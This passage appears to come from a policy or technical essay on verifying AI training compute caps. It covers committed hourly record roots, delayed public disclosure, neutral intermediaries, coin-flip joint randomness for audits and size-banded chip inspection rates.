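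For AI training, the Verifier could receive the hourly roots immediately, while the public would receive monthly chip-days and the length of each job a year later. The delay would stop competitors from using the figures to predict a launch. The developer could not rewrite its history during that year, because the Verifier would already have the roots.

The public would have to rely on the Verifier in the meantime. An employee who knew about a secret run, for example, could not see that it was missing from the published figures until a year later. A corrupt Verifier might also help the developer replace old roots before publication. To prevent this, the Verifier could publish one combined root each day for all the sites it monitors. This would lock in every site's records without revealing anything about a particular site.

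Rival states might not want even the Verifier to receive live records. A neutral body could receive the roots, log when each one arrived and pass them on after an agreed delay. If the roots came every hour regardless of activity, the neutral body would learn almost nothing from them. But if the Verifier had to wait a month before it could challenge a record, a developer could finish a run above the cap before anyone checked it.

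### Inspections at a constant rate

A Verifier can hide its suspicions and the milestones of a run by making the same number of checks every week and choosing the records at random. The Prover may not trust the Verifier to choose randomly, so the two could run the coin-flip protocol after the week's roots have arrived and use the result to select the leaves to challenge or the chips to inspect.

Cankaya and colleagues prepare random numbers in advance for their taps, but in an audit this would tell a dishonest Prover which records to keep clean. The side that reveals its number last can also calculate the result first. If the Prover revealed last and saw that the draw would select a false record, it might pretend that its device had failed. An agreement would have to treat a missing number as a failed audit, or at least investigate it.

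Joint randomness also keeps the Verifier's challenges from becoming predictable. Chalkias and colleagues warn that an exchange could use earlier audits to predict which customers were unlikely to check their balances, and leave those balances out. A developer could do the same if the Verifier usually challenged records from the start of a run and seldom from the middle.

The main drawback is that the Verifier cannot act on a tip. Suppose a developer has falsified one of the 400 stretches in a run. A Verifier that knew which one to check could expose it with a single challenge, but a random sample of 45 would include it only 11% of the time. As a compromise, the Verifier could choose five of the 45 itself. An outsider would still see 45 challenges, but the Prover could work out which 40 came from the random draw, and so which five the Verifier chose.

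The inspection rate can stay constant over time and still differ between owners. To reach the 90% detection rate in Shavit's example, the Verifier needs about 60 chip inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips and 6,020 for an owner of 10 million. Giving both owners 600 inspections would reduce the chance of catching the larger one to about 20%, while giving both 6,020 would subject the smaller one to a hundred times as many as necessary.

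Setting the number of inspections by broad size bands would be a reasonable compromise. Every owner with one to three million chips could have the number needed for three million, about 1,800 a year. An owner with one million would have three times as many as it needed, but observers could infer only its band from the number, and satellite images often allow a closer estimate than that.
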